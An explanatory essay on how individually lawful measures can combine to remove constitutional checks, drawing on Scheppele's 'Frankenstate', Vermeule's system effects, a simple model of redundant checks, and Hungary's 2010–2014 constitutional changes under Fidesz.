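# Individually lawful acts that combine into an unconstitutional whole

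## What does it mean for lawful measures to form an unconstitutional whole?

A constitution sets out who holds public power, how they get it and who can stop them. Governments have often escaped these limits openly, through a coup or a cancelled election. Legal scholars have more recently studied a less obvious way, in which a government passes a series of measures that are each lawful by the usual tests but together give it power that courts, auditors, the press and voters can no longer effectively check. The best-known case is Hungary under Viktor Orbán, whose party, Fidesz, governed from 2010 until it lost the April 2026 election.

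Two Hungarian budget rules show how measures that are defensible separately can be dangerous together. One let a budget council veto any budget that added to the national debt, with no deadline for the veto. The other, in the constitution, let the president dissolve parliament and call new elections if parliament had not passed a budget by 31 March. The first rule protects future taxpayers by limiting borrowing, and the second gives a deadlocked parliament a reason to agree. Together, they allow the council to wait until late March to veto the budget, after which the president can dissolve even a newly elected parliament. Kim Lane Scheppele's *Not Your Father's Authoritarianism* (2013) drew attention to the pair and added that Fidesz loyalists filled the council and held the presidency. With neutral people in those posts, the rules would be clumsy but not dangerous. Fidesz stayed in office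 until 2026, so for more than a decade there was no opposition government to use the rules against. The example is still evidence of a real danger, because the rules allowed this use whether or not anyone tried it.

A lawyer who examined either rule alone could approve it in good faith. The composition problem is that measures can each be lawful and still be incompatible with constitutional government as a set. In such cases a check is lost, meaning an institution able to block, review, expose or punish an act of those in power.

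### Courts, amendments and majorities

Judicial review is a court's power to test a law or an official act against the constitution and set it aside if it fails. Hungary gave this power to a separate Constitutional Court, which before 2012 could review virtually any law without waiting for a case in which the law had harmed someone. Hungary's parliament had a single chamber and the government depended on that chamber's majority, so the Court was the main check on political power.

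Judges measure laws against the constitution, so whoever can amend it can change the standard the judges apply. Many countries therefore make amendment difficult. In Hungary one vote by two thirds of parliament was enough, and a party or coalition with that many seats has a constitutional majority. Scheppele thinks this easy rule made sense alongside so strong a court, because it let parliament override the rare ruling that a very large majority opposed. Parliament used it that way once in more than twenty years. In 2010, Fidesz won 53 per cent of the party-list vote, which a disproportionate election law turned into 68 per cent of the seats. A single party could then respond to an unwelcome judgment by rewriting the text the judges had relied on, or by removing the subject from the Court's jurisdiction.

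Some courts hold that they can strike down an amendment too. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional amendments, a change made by the correct procedure is still void if it destroys the constitution's core. Turkey's Constitutional Court adopted that doctrine. In decisions of 2011 and 2013, Hungary's Constitutional Court declined to review the content of amendments and considered only the procedure parliament had used to pass them.

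The Venice Commission, formally the European Commission for Democracy through Law, appears in these disputes more often than any other body outside the national courts. It advises on constitutional law for the Council of Europe, the continent's human-rights organisation, which is separate from the European Union. Its advice can be as specific as recommending that the size of an electoral district depart from the norm by no more than 10 per cent. Scheppele's *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* compares that standard with actual European practice. No government has to obey the Commission, but its opinions carry weight because others rely on them, including the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's own monitors.

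### The Frankenstate and the checklist

Scheppele called the result of the Hungarian changes a "Frankenstate" in *The rule of law and the Frankenstate: Why Governance Checklists Do Not Work* (2013), published in the journal *Governance*. The article criticizes lists of features, such as regular elections or an independent audit office, that assessors tick off to judge how well a country is governed. The European Union had relied on such lists to judge countries that wanted to join. In *Rethinking Europe's "Rule of Law" and Enlargement Agenda* (2012), Nicolaidis and Kleinfeld had already called this the "anatomical method" and pressed for an overhaul.

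*Not Your Father's Authoritarianism*, which Scheppele published in a political science newsletter earlier in 2013, compares a Frankenstate to the monster that Victor Frankenstein builds from pieces of other bodies in Mary Shelley's novel. The state's provisions are each acceptable in some democracy, but together they remove accountability.

The argument against checklists starts from the fact that sound democracies differ. Some have only two serious parties, some have a single-chamber parliament, and some have no independent ombudsman to investigate complaints against the administration. A fair assessor cannot fail a country for any one of these, since countries in good standing would fail too. But in those countries something else usually serves the missing institution's purpose. A government can combine these gaps, leave out whatever made up for them elsewhere, and still pass every item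 on the list. Any list strict enough to exclude such a Frankenstate would therefore also exclude healthy democracies.

An assessor may even record damage as improvement. Fidesz gave longer terms to the heads of offices such as the state audit office and the public prosecutor, and required a two-thirds vote to appoint them. On paper, both changes protect independence. But Fidesz held two thirds of the seats in parliament, so it could choose every office-holder and keep them in place for years even if it lost an election.

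Scheppele's claim that no one part of a Frankenstate is objectionable is overstated. The same essay reports that the Hungarian Constitutional Court and the European Court of Justice both found the sudden lowering of the judges' retirement age unlawful. Real programmes mix lawful measures with unlawful ones. The example does support the narrower point that much of such an arrangement can survive the removal of one illegal part. Hungary complied and took the judges back, but not in their old leadership posts.

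Checklists have also changed since 2013. The Venice Commission adopted an updated Rule of Law Checklist in December 2025, and Biagi's *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist of the Venice Commission* describes two new headings, one for checks and balances and one for constitutional review. The phrase "checks and balances" appears 23 times in the new version, up from once in the 2016 version. Biagi quotes Rafael Bustos Gisbert, who helped draft the update, as insisting that assessors must judge the answers as a whole and never one by one, because a practice that makes good sense in one system can do great harm in another. This is very nearly Scheppele's complaint. But it is guidance for assessors, and the questions on the list still come one at a time. Assessors must rely on their own judgment for the hard part, which is how to weigh the answers together.

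### Three meanings of "unconstitutional"

Two people can agree on every fact about Hungary and still disagree over whether the result was unconstitutional, because "unconstitutional" has more than one meaning.

When practising lawyers call something unconstitutional, they usually mean that a court could strike it down. A set of measures is unconstitutional in this judicial sense only if a court has jurisdiction over them, they breach a legal norm together, and the judges are willing to consider them together. The advantage of this definition is that a judgment settles the matter. However, a government can make its programme cease to be unconstitutional in this sense, without changing the programme, by removing the court's jurisdiction or appointing enough of its judges.

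"Unconstitutional" can also mean that the measures contradict the constitution's own principles, whether or not any court can act. Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) distinguishes *legalism* from *constitutionalism*. A law satisfies legalism if the legislature enacted it according to the rules, whatever it contains. It satisfies constitutionalism only if its content also respects the principles of a liberal legal order, including individual rights and limits on public power. The usual remedy for a properly enacted law that violates those principles is for a court to annul it, and Scheppele sees this as one reason some leaders begin by disabling the constitutional court.

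But a majority large enough to amend the constitution can also rewrite its principles, making constitutional what was previously unconstitutional. After that, neither the court's rulings nor the text provides grounds for objection. The measures are then unconstitutional only in the accountability sense, in that they leave the rulers answerable to nobody even though the text permits every one of them. This standard comes from political theory. Scheppele's version is "self-sustaining democracy", a system in which people can go on choosing their leaders, holding them to account and replacing them. Besides elections, this requires parties able to compete, media with more than one owner or viewpoint, independent judges and neutral election officials, among other things.

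Suppose a ruling party passes a statute that lets it alone choose the country's judges. Independent judges may annul the statute while they still sit. Once the party has filled the bench, the statute still contradicts the separation of powers, but no court will rule that it does. If the party then writes the appointment rule into the constitution and deletes whatever conflicted with it, the statute no longer contradicts the constitution's text. The effect on accountability is the same at every stage, so the claim that a country is a Frankenstate rests on the accountability meaning. From here on, "unconstitutional whole" has that meaning, except where a court has ruled on several measures together and the judicial meaning is at issue.

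The drawback of this choice is vagueness. Scheppele concedes that it is "fiendishly difficult" to write one specification that fits all constitutional democracies. Britain and the United States both count as constitutional democracies, but Britain has little separation of powers and its parliament has traditionally had the last word against the courts, while the United States separates powers sharply and gives its courts strong review. So the absence of one institution does not by itself prove that a country is not a constitutional democracy, and a critic has to trace what still restrains the government there.

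Accountability also comes in degrees. In 2013 Scheppele wrote that anyone who challenged the distribution of power in a Frankenstate faced "hopeless odds". Hungarian voters removed Orbán in 2026, so the strongest form of the claim, that Fidesz had made itself impossible to vote out, was wrong. A weaker form, that Fidesz had damaged other checks that would still need rebuilding after it lost, looks much better. ECPS's *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, an interview that followed Péter Magyar's victory, lists the priorities as reforming the Constitutional Court, restoring judicial checks and writing a new election law.

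### Neighbouring problems and neighbouring terms

Open illegality is a different problem, though the same government may do both. Javier Corrales (2015), in *Autocratic Legalism in Venezuela*, counts more than 45 types of irregularity in sixteen Venezuelan elections under Hugo Chávez and his successor, including breaches of spending limits and polling stations that stayed open past their hours. A captured court may refuse to act on these irregularities, but a critic can still name the act and the rule it broke, which is impossible when the harm comes only from the combination of lawful acts.

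A single bad law is a different problem, because its fault can be found by reading that law alone. A Venezuelan statute of 2010, for example, barred organisations that "defend political rights" from taking any foreign money and exposed their directors to a ban of up to eight years on running for office. Corrales warns that finding the fault can take careful reading, since drafters often placed the clause that favoured the executive among others that gave something to citizens. With the Hungarian budget rules, however, even a careful reading of the debt veto alone would not have revealed the dissolution power.

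Scheppele has used two other terms for this idea. *Hungary and the End of Politics*, published in The Nation in May 2014, describes Orbán as having launched a "constitutional coup", meaning that the outcome resembled a seizure of power although the means were legal. Orbán preferred "revolution through the ballot box". The second term, "autocratic legalism", is more developed. Corrales used it first, for the use, abuse and non-use of law in the service of the executive. Non-use covers election irregularities, so his concept includes plain lawbreaking. In 2018 Scheppele applied the term to leaders who use an election victory and legal change for illiberal ends, and emphasized the deliberate making of new law. Five years later, in *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy*, Scheppele acknowledged that this may have been too narrow. Leaders in Brazil, India and South Africa had often exploited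 existing weaknesses in the system, and some had let institutions fail for lack of staff or money.

These terms describe what a leader does, usually on purpose. The composition problem can arise without a plan, because several ministries could create the same gap in constitutional protections through separate reforms, each for decent reasons. Even when there is a plan, the people carrying it out may not be aware of it. According to Scheppele, Fidesz prepared its programme in opposition by dividing the drafting into many small pieces and giving each to a different private law firm. She could not tell whether the lawyers outside the party understood what they were building.

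## How can a set of measures have an effect that none of them has alone?

A lawyer at one of those firms could have checked every clause of an assigned draft and still not known what the whole programme would do. Adrian Vermeule, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, described the general problem in *System Effects and the Constitution* (2009). He defines a system effect as a difference between the properties of a group and those of its members taken individually.

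Condorcet's paradox, one of Vermeule's examples, can arise with only three voters. Suppose a town can build a school, a road or a park. Anna ranks them in that order. Ben prefers the road, then the park, then the school, and Clara prefers the park, then the school, then the road. Although each voter's preferences are consistent, the group's are contradictory, because by two votes to one it prefers the school to the road, the road to the park, and the park to the school.

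### Composition and division

People who overlook system effects tend to make one of two mistakes. They infer that a whole has a property because each of its parts has it (the fallacy of composition), or that each part has a property because the whole has it (the fallacy of division). In *The Judiciary Is a They, Not an It*, Vermeule (2003) accused legal theorists of such errors when they treat the courts as a single actor.

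Vermeule's example of composition is the mistaken belief that politically biased judges must produce politically biased rulings. If four judges on a court of nine lean left and four lean right, their biases can cancel, leaving a moderate ninth judge to decide the case. Pursley (2014), in *Properties in Constitutional Systems*, recounts a similar argument about elections, in which uninformed voters choose at random and split about evenly, so the informed voters decide the result. In both examples, the errors cancel only if they point in different directions.

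The belief that a democratic constitution can contain only democratic institutions is an example of the fallacy of division. Many democracies let unelected judges overrule elected legislators, and few people think this alone makes those countries undemocratic.

Vermeule (2011), in *The System of the Constitution*, calls a constitutional order a "system of systems", because people combine into institutions and institutions combine into a state. The fallacies of composition and division can occur at either level, and a Frankenstate makes both easy to commit. Someone commits the first by approving the whole because every law in it is acceptable, and the second by condemning every law because the whole is unaccountable. The second mistake might lead them to oppose long terms for auditors even in countries where those terms protect the auditors' independence.

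Some properties carry over from parts to whole, but others don't. If every measure in a package raises spending, so does the package. Pursley illustrates the difference with water, whose weight is the sum of its molecules' weights but whose liquidity comes from how the molecules interact. Accountability is more like liquidity, since it depends on how institutions act on one another.

### Bad parts in a good whole, and good parts in a bad one

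Vermeule first used these ideas to defend the US Constitution against criticism from the law professor Sanford Levinson. Levinson had condemned its features one at a time, including the Senate's over-representation of small states, life tenure for Supreme Court justices and the number of bodies that can block a law. In *Second-Best Democracy*, Vermeule (2006) granted for the sake of argument that each feature was undemocratic, but argued that the Constitution as a whole need not be.

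One reason is that two objectionable features can compensate for each other. The House, the Senate, the president and the courts can each block a law, which makes it hard for a majority to change anything. Congress has partly got around this by giving executive agencies broad authority to make rules, which a new administration can revise. This strengthens the president. Levinson disliked both the obstacles to legislation and strong presidents, but Vermeule argued that, by Levinson's own standards, a system with both is better than a system with only one. A critic who judged each feature separately would expect removing either one to improve the system.

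Undemocratic power may also do less harm if rival groups share it. The Senate favours small states, the Electoral College favours groups with influence in closely contested states, and the Supreme Court's power benefits legal elites. No single group gains from all three. Vermeule compares them to feudal lords, arguing that it would be best to have none, but that many lords who restrain one another are better than one.

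This idea rests on the theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. If one condition for an ideal arrangement cannot be met, meeting as many of the others as possible is not necessarily the best course. *Constitutional Systems Theory* (Bednar 2013) gives a hypothetical case in which a federation needs an independent court to police the boundary between national and state power, and the court stays independent only while several parties compete. If one party becomes dominant, the court may end up serving the national government. Keeping the court could then be worse than having none, because without it everybody would see that the boundary disputes were political.

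The same theory explains how attractive reforms can produce a bad result. Vermeule imagines Americans abolishing the Senate and electing the remaining chamber by proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes, but keeping a powerful presidency. Both reforms can reasonably be defended on democratic grounds. But proportional representation tends to produce many small parties, so the president would no longer face one large opposition party, and the Senate would be gone too. Vermeule sees in this "a real worry about executive dictatorship". The evidence about small parties comes mostly from Latin American democracies that were often shaky for other reasons, as Vermeule concedes, so the danger is plausible but not established.

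Vermeule also calls the beneficial offsets speculative. Bednar similarly argues, on behalf of the libertarian legal scholar Richard Epstein, that showing a system with broken parts could work does not show that it will. Anyone who defends a bad institution as part of a good whole must therefore identify what offsets the harm and show that the offset still works.

### Why separate verdicts cannot settle the question

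These American examples depend on contested judgments about politics. A simpler case proves the point without them. Suppose a country has two checks, a court and an auditor, and either can stop an abuse of power. Parliament is considering three measures:

- m1 takes away the court's power of review.
- m2 abolishes the auditor.
- m3 renames a ministry and affects neither check.

A reviewer passes any measure that would, on its own, leave at least one working check. All three measures pass. If parliament enacts m1 and m3, the auditor remains, but if it enacts m1 and m2, no working check remains. Both pairs receive the same verdicts, "pass, pass", so someone who knows only the verdicts must judge the pairs alike and will be wrong about one of them. No way of combining the verdicts can fix this, because they do not contain the information that distinguishes the pairs.

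Reporting how many checks each measure removes would give more detail, but not always enough to show whether any check survives. The count would be one for m1 and zero for m3, which tells those pairs apart. But suppose a further measure, m4, also disables the court, by leaving its seats empty. Measures m1 and m4 each remove one check, and the auditor survives. Measures m1 and m2 also each remove one check, but no check survives. The reviewer would have to report which check each measure removes, and whoever compared those reports would be reviewing the set.

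Knowing that one measure fails the review does not settle the verdict on the whole set either. Suppose m5 abolishes both the court and the auditor, and m6 creates a new tribunal that can stop abuses. On its own, m5 fails the review and m6 passes, but together they leave the country with a working tribunal. If m5 is instead combined with the harmless m3, one measure again fails and the other passes, but the country has no check at all.

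### Five imperfect checks

Checks rarely stop every abuse, and a government can weaken accountability long before it removes the last check. Suppose five checks each stop an attempted abuse half the time, and one check's failure makes another's no more or less likely. An abuse succeeds only if all five fail, which happens in one attempt out of 32, or about 3 per cent. Each check the government removes doubles the success rate.

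| Checks left | Attempts that succeed | Rise since the previous step (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | – |
| 4 | 6.3% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 25 |
| 0 | 100% | 50 |

Suppose a rule forbids any measure that raises the success rate by more than 10 percentage points. One reviewer always compares a measure with the original system, in which all five checks existed. Removing any one check from that system adds about 3 points, so this reviewer approves all five removals and the country ends with no checks. The success rate rises by 97 points in total, although the five separate estimates add up to only about 16.

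Another reviewer updates the baseline after each measure takes effect. This reviewer accepts the first two removals but objects to the third, which would raise the success rate from 12.5 to 25 per cent. If the government had removed the same checks in a different order, the reviewer would have objected to a different measure, so no single one of the five measures did the damage. This reviewer must also know which checks are already gone, and cannot learn that from reading the draft.

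A government can get a similar result without abolishing any of the five bodies. Suppose one party controls them so tightly that either all of them stop an abuse or none does. The abuse then succeeds half the time, as it would if four of the five had closed. That estimate is optimistic, since it assumes that the party's own appointees stop half of its abuses.

### Four mechanisms

The simplest mechanism in these examples is the loss of redundancy. A system has redundancy when several parts can do the same job, so losing one matters little. Pursley gives the example of an ecosystem with three plentiful species of plankton that serve equally well as food. Losing one species may do very little harm, but only because the other two remain. Similarly, a minister can truthfully defend closing an audit office by pointing to the courts, and later defend limiting the courts by pointing to the press.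 Each defence relies on a check that a later measure may remove.

Shared control leaves the institutions in place but makes their decisions depend on one another. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. If one disciplined party held the US House, Senate and presidency, Tsebelis would count a single veto player, although the Constitution lists three. The count can change while the law stays the same. When French president François Mitterrand faced a right-wing parliamentary majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority had to pass them as ordinary laws instead. A president from the same majority would have had no political reason to refuse.

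Tsebelis's rule also covers bodies that are not under common control. A new veto player adds no constraint if its preferences lie between those of the existing ones, because it will accept any change they all accept. A government can therefore create a new oversight body and truthfully call it independent without making any abuse harder. The new body adds a constraint only if it would refuse something the others would allow.

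Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes applied similar reasoning to the United States in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers". The article challenged the textbook belief that the separation of powers itself supplies checks and balances, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*. In their view, much depends on whether different parties control the different branches.

But members of one party do not always act together. Gregory Elinson examined the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Donald Trump, along with major efforts to change immigration, healthcare and social security law. Elinson concludes that disagreement within parties, and not only whether one party controls both branches, is central to how far a president threatens the authority of Congress. In the five-check model, if two independent factions of the ruling party control the five bodies between them, the abuse succeeds a quarter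 of the time instead of half. A critic who alleges shared control should therefore show that the office-holders act together, not only that they belong to the same party.

A third mechanism combines a new power with the removal of review. Suppose officials attempt 32 abuses a year and each of five checks stops about half the attempts that reach it, so about one succeeds. Parliament then lets a regulator fine newspapers, which raises the number of attempts to 128. With all five checks in place, about four succeed. Removing two checks without creating the new power would also let about four succeed. If parliament does both, about 16 succeed. Each measure alone adds three successful abuses a year, but together they add 15. Someone reviewing the regulator's powers may reasonably assume that newspapers can appeal, while someone reviewing the courts' jurisdiction may see no dangerous power that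 the courts need to supervise.

Entrenchment, the remaining mechanism, can prolong the damage by making a rule or an appointment hard for a later majority to undo. At 16 successful abuses a year, the total is 64 if a government restores the checks after four years, but 192 if restoring them takes a two-thirds vote that nobody can assemble for twelve years. Before the damage, the same voting rule would have protected five working checks. As Tsebelis argues, whether stability is desirable depends on what one thinks of the status quo.

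Entrenchment is also less secure than it looks on paper. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011) starts by observing that constitutional rules work only if officials, majorities and other powerful groups are committed to following them. A two-thirds rule binds a new government only while enough of them insist on it. To judge how long a measure will last, a reviewer has to ask who would defend it as well as how many votes its repeal would take.

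The mechanisms often occur together. For example, Hungary's two budget rules were dangerous largely because of shared control, and long terms for the office-holders would entrench that control.

### What the model leaves out

The arithmetic treats each check's success rate as fixed, but institutions react to one another. Vermeule, reviewing a book on judicial review, describes two possible reactions. Legislators and judges may each leave the hard work to the other, so that both do worse than either would alone. Or legislators may work more carefully because they expect judges to examine the result, which Vermeule calls a "sentinel effect". Either reaction changes how much harm removing a check does. If one of the five is removed and the other four become more vigilant, each stopping 58 per cent of abuses instead of 50, the removal does no harm. If the removed check kept the others alert,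 the harm is greater than the table shows.

The model also assumes a reviewer who calculates honestly and has no stake in the outcome. Eric Posner and Vermeule (2013), in *Inside or Outside the System?*, call this kind of assumption the "inside/outside fallacy". They give the example of a theorist who assumes that ambition drives politicians but expects judges to use their powers for the common good. A ruling party that can capture five checks may also be able to capture the reviewer. In that case the reviewer is part of the system, a sixth check with its own chance of failing.

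The model also leaves out the good reforms that checks block. If the five bodies block good reforms as often as they block abuses, only 3 per cent of good reforms survive. According to an essay in Boston Review (2025), American checks and balances constrain the public far more than they constrain elites, and protect people who benefit from existing arrangements. The 3 per cent figure does not depend on that claim. Removing a check could be a sound reform if that check mostly blocked useful laws and the others still stopped most abuses. To judge the removal, one would need to know what share of abuses and what share of good measures each check stops.

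Reliable estimates of either number are scarce. Bednar recommends "knock-out experiments", which ecologists use to learn how a system behaves when one component stops working, but notes that they are uncommon and perhaps absent in constitutional studies. Researchers cannot close a country's courts as an experiment, so they have to rely on countries whose governments changed several institutions at once. The figures of one half and 10 percentage points are therefore only illustrations. The two-check proof does not rely on them, since it depends only on which checks remain.

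## What did Hungary change between 2010 and 2014, and how did the changes work together?

In April 2010 Fidesz and its small ally, the Christian Democrats (KDNP), won about 53 per cent of the party-list vote and 262 of the 386 seats in Hungary's parliament, four more than they needed to amend the constitution. The Socialists, who had governed for eight years, fell to 59 seats. Jobbik, a radical-right party, won 47, and LMP, a new green party, won 16.

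An earlier coalition of Socialists and liberals also held more than two thirds of the seats, from 1994 to 1998, but it chose not to write a constitution alone. According to Halmai's *The Evolution and Gestalt of the Hungarian Constitution*, the coalition let a drafting committee adopt only what five of the six parties in parliament supported. The attempt failed in 1996, when some Socialists withheld their votes. Viktor Orbán had a different aim. In a September 2009 speech, he predicted that one large party would soon occupy the centre of Hungarian politics and set national policy "not through constant debates".

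### The measures

Parliament amended the old constitution twelve times before the Fundamental Law replaced it on 1 January 2012, then amended the new one four times by March 2013. Most of the dates below come from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Request for the opening of a monitoring procedure in respect of Hungary* (2013), which two assembly members prepared after three visits to the country.

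| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2010 | Limit of 200 members for future parliaments |
| 5 July 2010 | New committee for nominating constitutional judges; end of a rule that four fifths of MPs must agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution |
| November 2010 | Loss of most of the Constitutional Court's power to review budget and tax laws; nine-year term and two-thirds election for the prosecutor general |
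| December 2010 | Constitutional footing for a new media authority, whose president the prime minister appoints for nine years; the same person chairs the Media Council, and two thirds of parliament elect its other four members |
| 18 April 2011 | Adoption of the Fundamental Law, including the Budget Council's veto |
| June 2011 | Faster enlargement of the Constitutional Court from 11 to 15 judges |
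| December 2011 | New election law and most of the other cardinal laws |
| 1 January 2012 | Fundamental Law in force; judges' retirement age down from 70 to 62; new National Judicial Office to run the courts; new authority in place of the data protection commissioner |
| 11 March 2013 | Fourth Amendment, which put rules that the Constitutional Court had annulled into the constitution |

Several of these changes dealt with real problems. The old constitution, a communist text from 1949 that reformers had rewritten in 1989, described itself as temporary. The public favoured a smaller parliament. Nobody had redrawn the electoral districts since 1989, and the Constitutional Court had found their unequal sizes unconstitutional.

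The procedure was harder to defend. Individual MPs from the governing parties introduced nine of the twelve amendments to the old constitution, which avoided the public consultation legally required for government bills. The government sent eight million voters a questionnaire about the Fundamental Law before anyone had introduced a draft. About 900,000 replied to its twelve questions, one of which was whether parents should be able to vote on behalf of their children. The four-fifths rule should have given the opposition a say in the drafting process, but two thirds of MPs were enough to repeal it.

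### The Constitutional Court

A dispute over one tax led to the first limits on the Court. In August 2010 parliament amended the constitution to allow some retroactive taxes, then imposed a 98 per cent tax on severance payments to dismissed public officials. The Court annulled the tax in October. Within a month parliament had barred the Court from reviewing budget and tax laws against most of the constitution, and it then passed the tax again with five years' retroactive effect. The Court could still review these laws against a few rights, including human dignity, and in May 2011 it annulled the tax again for violating dignity. In June parliament brought forward the Court's planned enlargement and elected five new judges, including a sitting Fidesz MP who had helped propose the amendment.

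Few people defended severance pay for officials, but the limit on the Court covered far more than the tax on it. The limit was supposed to last only while public debt exceeded half of annual output. Szente (2025) points out in *Assessing Constitutional Resilience* that debt had been above 70 per cent since the limit began, so the temporary rule had been permanent in practice.

Parliament had already changed how judges were chosen for the Court. Until July 2010 each party in parliament had one seat on the nominating committee, so the largest party needed support from other parties to nominate a judge. An amendment then gave parties seats in proportion to their strength in parliament, which let Fidesz nominate alone. The final vote still required two thirds of parliament, which Fidesz and its ally had.

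The new judges and the narrower jurisdiction each made up for a weakness in the other. The old judges had shown that they could use even a short list of rights against the government, and new judges with full jurisdiction might still have ruled against the party that chose them. Even with both changes in place, the enlarged Court sometimes ruled against the government at first. It did so in July 2012 on judges' retirement, and that December it annulled most of the Transitional Provisions, a set of rules that parliament had passed alongside the Fundamental Law and treated as part of it.

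A third change reduced the number of cases. Before 2012 anyone could ask the Court to review a law, whether or not it affected them. The Fundamental Law reserved such requests for the government, the ombudsman and groups of at least a quarter of MPs. In the parliament of 2010 a quarter meant 97 members. The Socialists and LMP had 75 between them, so they could challenge a law only with the help of Jobbik, whose politics they abhorred. A quarter is not an extreme threshold, and a united opposition could have met it. The ombudsman also used his power, including to challenge the Transitional Provisions. Citizens gained the right to complain to the Court about judgments in their own cases. According to Szente, the overall effect was to shift the Court's attention from parliament's laws to the decisions of other judges.

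Parliament responded to the December ruling with the Fourth Amendment, which made many of the annulled rules part of the constitution. The amendment also addressed more recent defeats, including the Court's November 2012 ruling that punishing people for living in public places when they had no alternative violated human dignity. It allowed parliament and local councils to ban the practice in specified areas to protect public order, health or "cultural values". Human dignity had been sufficient grounds for striking down the severance tax, but a judge who invoked it for a homeless person now had to take account of a constitutional clause that expressly authorised the ban. The government replied that the clause permitted such bans but did not require them, and that courts could still review each one.

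The amendment also limited the Court's review of constitutional amendments to the procedure by which parliament passed them. In its December ruling, the Court had suggested that it might examine their content too. When the Court objected to a rule in a statute, parliament could therefore move the rule into the constitution, where the Court could not review its content. The Venice Commission found repeated cases of this since 2010 and considered it a systematic practice. The Commission accepted that parliaments may use amendments to overrule a court, but only in particular cases and after wide debate.

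Another clause repealed all the Court's rulings from before 2012, which contained two decades of reasoning about rights. The Commission feared that ordinary judges would lose their main guide to the constitution. The clause affected the Court itself less than its wording suggested, and by June 2013 the Court had cited its old case law again.

### Which pieces were unlawful?

Parliament lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. Taken alone, this looks like a minor pension reform that brought judges closer to the rules for other workers, but it also removed about a tenth of judges within a short time, including many senior ones. On the same day, the president of the National Judicial Office took over the management of the courts from a council of judges. Parliament elected the president for nine years by a two-thirds vote. The president could cancel the outcome of a competition for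 a judge's post and move cases from one court to another. Together, the changes created vacancies and gave a person chosen by Fidesz great influence over who filled them.

The Constitutional Court annulled the new age limit in July 2012. In November the EU's Court of Justice also ruled against Hungary, holding that such an abrupt change discriminated against older judges. But the Office had had months to fill the posts, and the law that followed let a former court president return to that position only if it was still vacant.

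Parliament also abolished the post of data protection commissioner more than two years before the commissioner's term ended, and Hungary's president appointed the head of the new authority to a nine-year term. In April 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken the EU law requiring data protection supervisors to be independent, because a supervisor who can lose the post early has a reason to please the government. The new head stayed in office after the ruling. The European Court of Human Rights found that Hungary had also violated the rights of András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court. Baka had criticised the judicial reforms, and parliament ended his term early when it renamed the court the Curia.

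Some of the measures were unlawful, as the two rulings on the severance tax and the one on the Transitional Provisions show. But the government could often keep much of the benefit after losing a case. In December 2011, for example, the Court annulled a law on churches because MPs had made last-minute changes that broke parliament's rules of procedure. Parliament then changed the rules and passed the law again.

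One exception was Parliament's attempt to require citizens to register before they could vote, a rule that tends to keep less organised people from voting. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement, and the authorities dropped it for the 2014 election.

### The next government's budget

Some of the changes would have mattered most if Fidesz had lost an election. A new government with an ordinary majority could not have changed a cardinal law on its own, because that took two thirds of the MPs present. Hungary had used such laws since 1989 for subjects including elections, the police and the courts. The Fundamental Law extended them to family protection, the basic rules of taxation and pensions, the central bank and the Budget Council.

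Suppose an opposition coalition had won 110 of the 199 seats in 2014 and wanted to fund higher pensions by taxing high earners more.

1. The basic tax and pension rules are in cardinal laws, so Fidesz can block both changes with its remaining seats.
2. The coalition looks for other ways to help pensioners and borrows to pay for them. The budget now adds to the national debt, which gives the Budget Council a reason to veto it.
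3. The coalition cannot replace the council's three members. One is the head of the State Audit Office, whose twelve-year term began in 2010. Another is the central bank's president, who was Orbán's economy minister until March 2013 and has a six-year term. The country's president chose the third, also for six years.
4. It cannot remove the council's veto either, because the constitution contains it.
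5. If there is no budget by 31 March, the president of Hungary, whom the previous parliament elected in 2012, may dissolve parliament.
6. The coalition then has to fight another election on a map that it did not have the votes to redraw.

The outcome is not inevitable. A cautious coalition could balance its budget, and a president who dissolved parliament for party advantage might make the coalition more popular. But the threat of dissolution could affect policy even if no one carried it out. A finance minister who wanted to avoid an early election would have to find out what the council would accept before writing the budget.

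This example depends on all three kinds of protection. If a simple majority could have changed tax law, the coalition could have raised the money and given the council less reason to object. If council members had served shorter terms, the coalition could have appointed new ones. If the president had lacked the power to dissolve parliament, a veto would have caused difficulties that spring but would not have led to an election.

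Before most of the cardinal laws existed, the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011) warned that future elections would mean less if parliament needed a two-thirds majority to change even tax or family policy, because the winners could not carry out what they had promised. It accepted such majorities for the core of fundamental rights, judicial guarantees and parliamentary procedure.

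### The government's defence

Orbán's government considered the 2010 result a mandate for sweeping change. It argued that parliament could make and amend the constitution with a two-thirds majority, so it was entitled to overrule the Constitutional Court. The Hungarian Government (2013) added that cardinal laws had been used for more than two decades, and that many of the disputed clauses in the Fourth Amendment only allowed parliament to pass further laws, which the Court could review. It complained that the Venice Commission had judged these clauses without looking at the laws that would implement them.

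Some of this is persuasive. Hungarian law did let two thirds of parliament change the constitution, and the voters had given Fidesz that majority, though the election system had enlarged it. The government also said that the number of cardinal laws had not grown, and the Commission did not dispute this. It objected to the subjects these laws covered and how detailed they were, since parliament had given cardinal status to whole statutes when it could have protected only their main principles.

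The government's argument about the Transitional Provisions is weaker. It said the Court's ruling had obliged it to move the annulled rules into the constitution, but the Court had left parliament to decide which of those rules it still needed and whether they belonged in the constitution or in an ordinary law.

The two sides appealed to different kinds of context. The government wanted the Commission to read each clause together with the statute that would implement it, which might make the clause look milder. The Commission read the clauses together with one another and with the earlier limits on the Court. The government's approach is better for finding out what one clause will do to the people it covers, but only the Commission's can show whether anyone can still stop parliament.

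In 2011 the Venice Commission welcomed a constitution founded on democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights, and noted that the drafters had followed the European Convention on Human Rights closely in places. By June 2013 it was much more worried. *Hungary*, a summary of its opinion on the Fourth Amendment, listed the practice of putting annulled rules into the constitution, the repeal of the old rulings and the limits on budget review. It concluded that, "taken together", these threatened constitutional justice and the basic principles of the Fundamental Law itself.

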